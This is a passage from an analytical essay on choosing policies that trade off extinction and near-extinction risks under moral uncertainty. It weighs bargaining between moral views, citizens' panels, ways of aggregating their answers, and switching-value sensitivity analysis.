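where *u* is an option's value on each view, *d* is its value if the negotiations fail, and *p* is the credence in the view. Multiplying all of one view's values by a million leaves the winner unchanged, so the method needs no common unit.

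If A and B are the only policies available and the two views have equal credence, the bargaining method recommends tossing a coin, at least if each view gets its worst available result when negotiations fail. Suppose there is also a compromise policy, D, with a 0.01 percent chance of extinction, a 0.1 percent chance of near-extinction and a 0.89 percent chance of a ten-million-death disaster. D is almost as good as A on the present-deaths view, and on the future-lives view it removes 90 percent of A's disadvantage compared with B. The bargaining method therefore selects D.

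But it is unclear what it would mean for negotiations between theories to fail, and the answer can change the result. The result also depends on how we group decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine someone who must choose both whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. The total view puts most weight on the choice about money, and common-sense morality puts most weight on the choice about killing. If the two choices are negotiated together, there is a good compromise in which each view gets its preferred option on the choice it gives most weight, but if they are negotiated separately, a coin toss settles each one.

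The formula also adds caution a second time, much as a tail average does with gamble scores. Maximising the product means maximising the average logarithm of each view's expected gain, even though the values already reflect that view's attitude to risk. As a result, the method gives the same score to splitting a donation between two causes and to tossing a suitably weighted coin to decide which cause gets everything. Few people who want to split their donations would accept the coin. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judge bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness.

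Even if these problems were solved, bargaining would select a policy without producing a severity score. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a version in which each view receives resources in proportion to its credence. An agency could use this to divide a safety budget, but not to decide whether to permit a single project, because that decision can't be divided.

### Public deliberation

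A citizens' panel could hear the arguments and question experts before answering the questions about gambles and planets. This should at least reduce mistakes. Schubert and colleagues found that a short reminder about the future changed many answers, so people's first reactions are probably not their considered views.

Health research gives little reason to expect different panels to agree. At least 12 of the 22 studies that Haagsma and colleagues reviewed included a panel meeting, and the highest and lowest values for severe depression both came from panels of medical experts that met. The choice of panel members also matters. In a study in Zimbabwe, the rankings of health professionals and the public had a correlation of only 0.32.

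A panel that still disagreed would have to combine its answers, and some methods avoid the problem of units. The geometric mean of 1.01 and 1.26 million is about 1,130, whichever outcome we fix at 1. However, it has no obvious justification as an estimate of how bad extinction is, and it doesn't work with zero or negative scores, which some people would give to permanent disempowerment. The median also gives the same answer in either unit, as long as the panel has an odd number of members. It matches a majority vote, since it is above five exactly when most members think the ratio is above five. But a one-vote majority can then override a minority that thinks far more is at stake.

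### Where the decision changes

A panel can hold that vote without agreeing on a number. Analysts call the value of an input at which a decision changes its *switching value*. The 1 percent credence in Greaves and Ord's example is one, and so is the ratio of five for policies A and B. To choose between those policies, each member only needs to say whether they would accept a 20 percent chance of extinction to avoid certain near-extinction, which is much easier than finding an exact point of indifference. Anyone who would accept has a ratio below five and should prefer A, and anyone who would refuse should prefer B. Any caution in the answers does no harm if the regulator wants to respect it, because both policies carry exactly a 1 percent chance of catastrophe.

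The switching value depends on the probabilities, which are uncertain too. If A's chance of extinction could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.2 percent, with ten-million-death disasters making up the rest of its 1 percent, the switching value could be anywhere from about 10 down to 2.5. An analyst should report that range. People with ratios of 1.01 or 1,000 would still know which option they preferred, while someone with a ratio of 5 would need better evidence about the risk.

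Disagreement about how to compare moral views can be reported in the same way. In the table above, all four methods give a ratio above five for anyone whose credence in the future-lives view is over 80 percent, and a ratio below five for anyone whose credence is under 0.0003 percent. Most people's credence probably lies between those figures, so whether their ratio is above five depends on the method. Sensitivity analysis can show this dependence but can't determine which method to use.

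It can also direct the search for better policies. Policy D has a lower tail average than both A and B for any severity ratio between about 1.1 and 40, so people who put the ratio below five and people who put it above five could agree on D. But someone who counts only present deaths would still slightly prefer A, and someone who counts 10¹⁶ future lives would still strongly prefer B.
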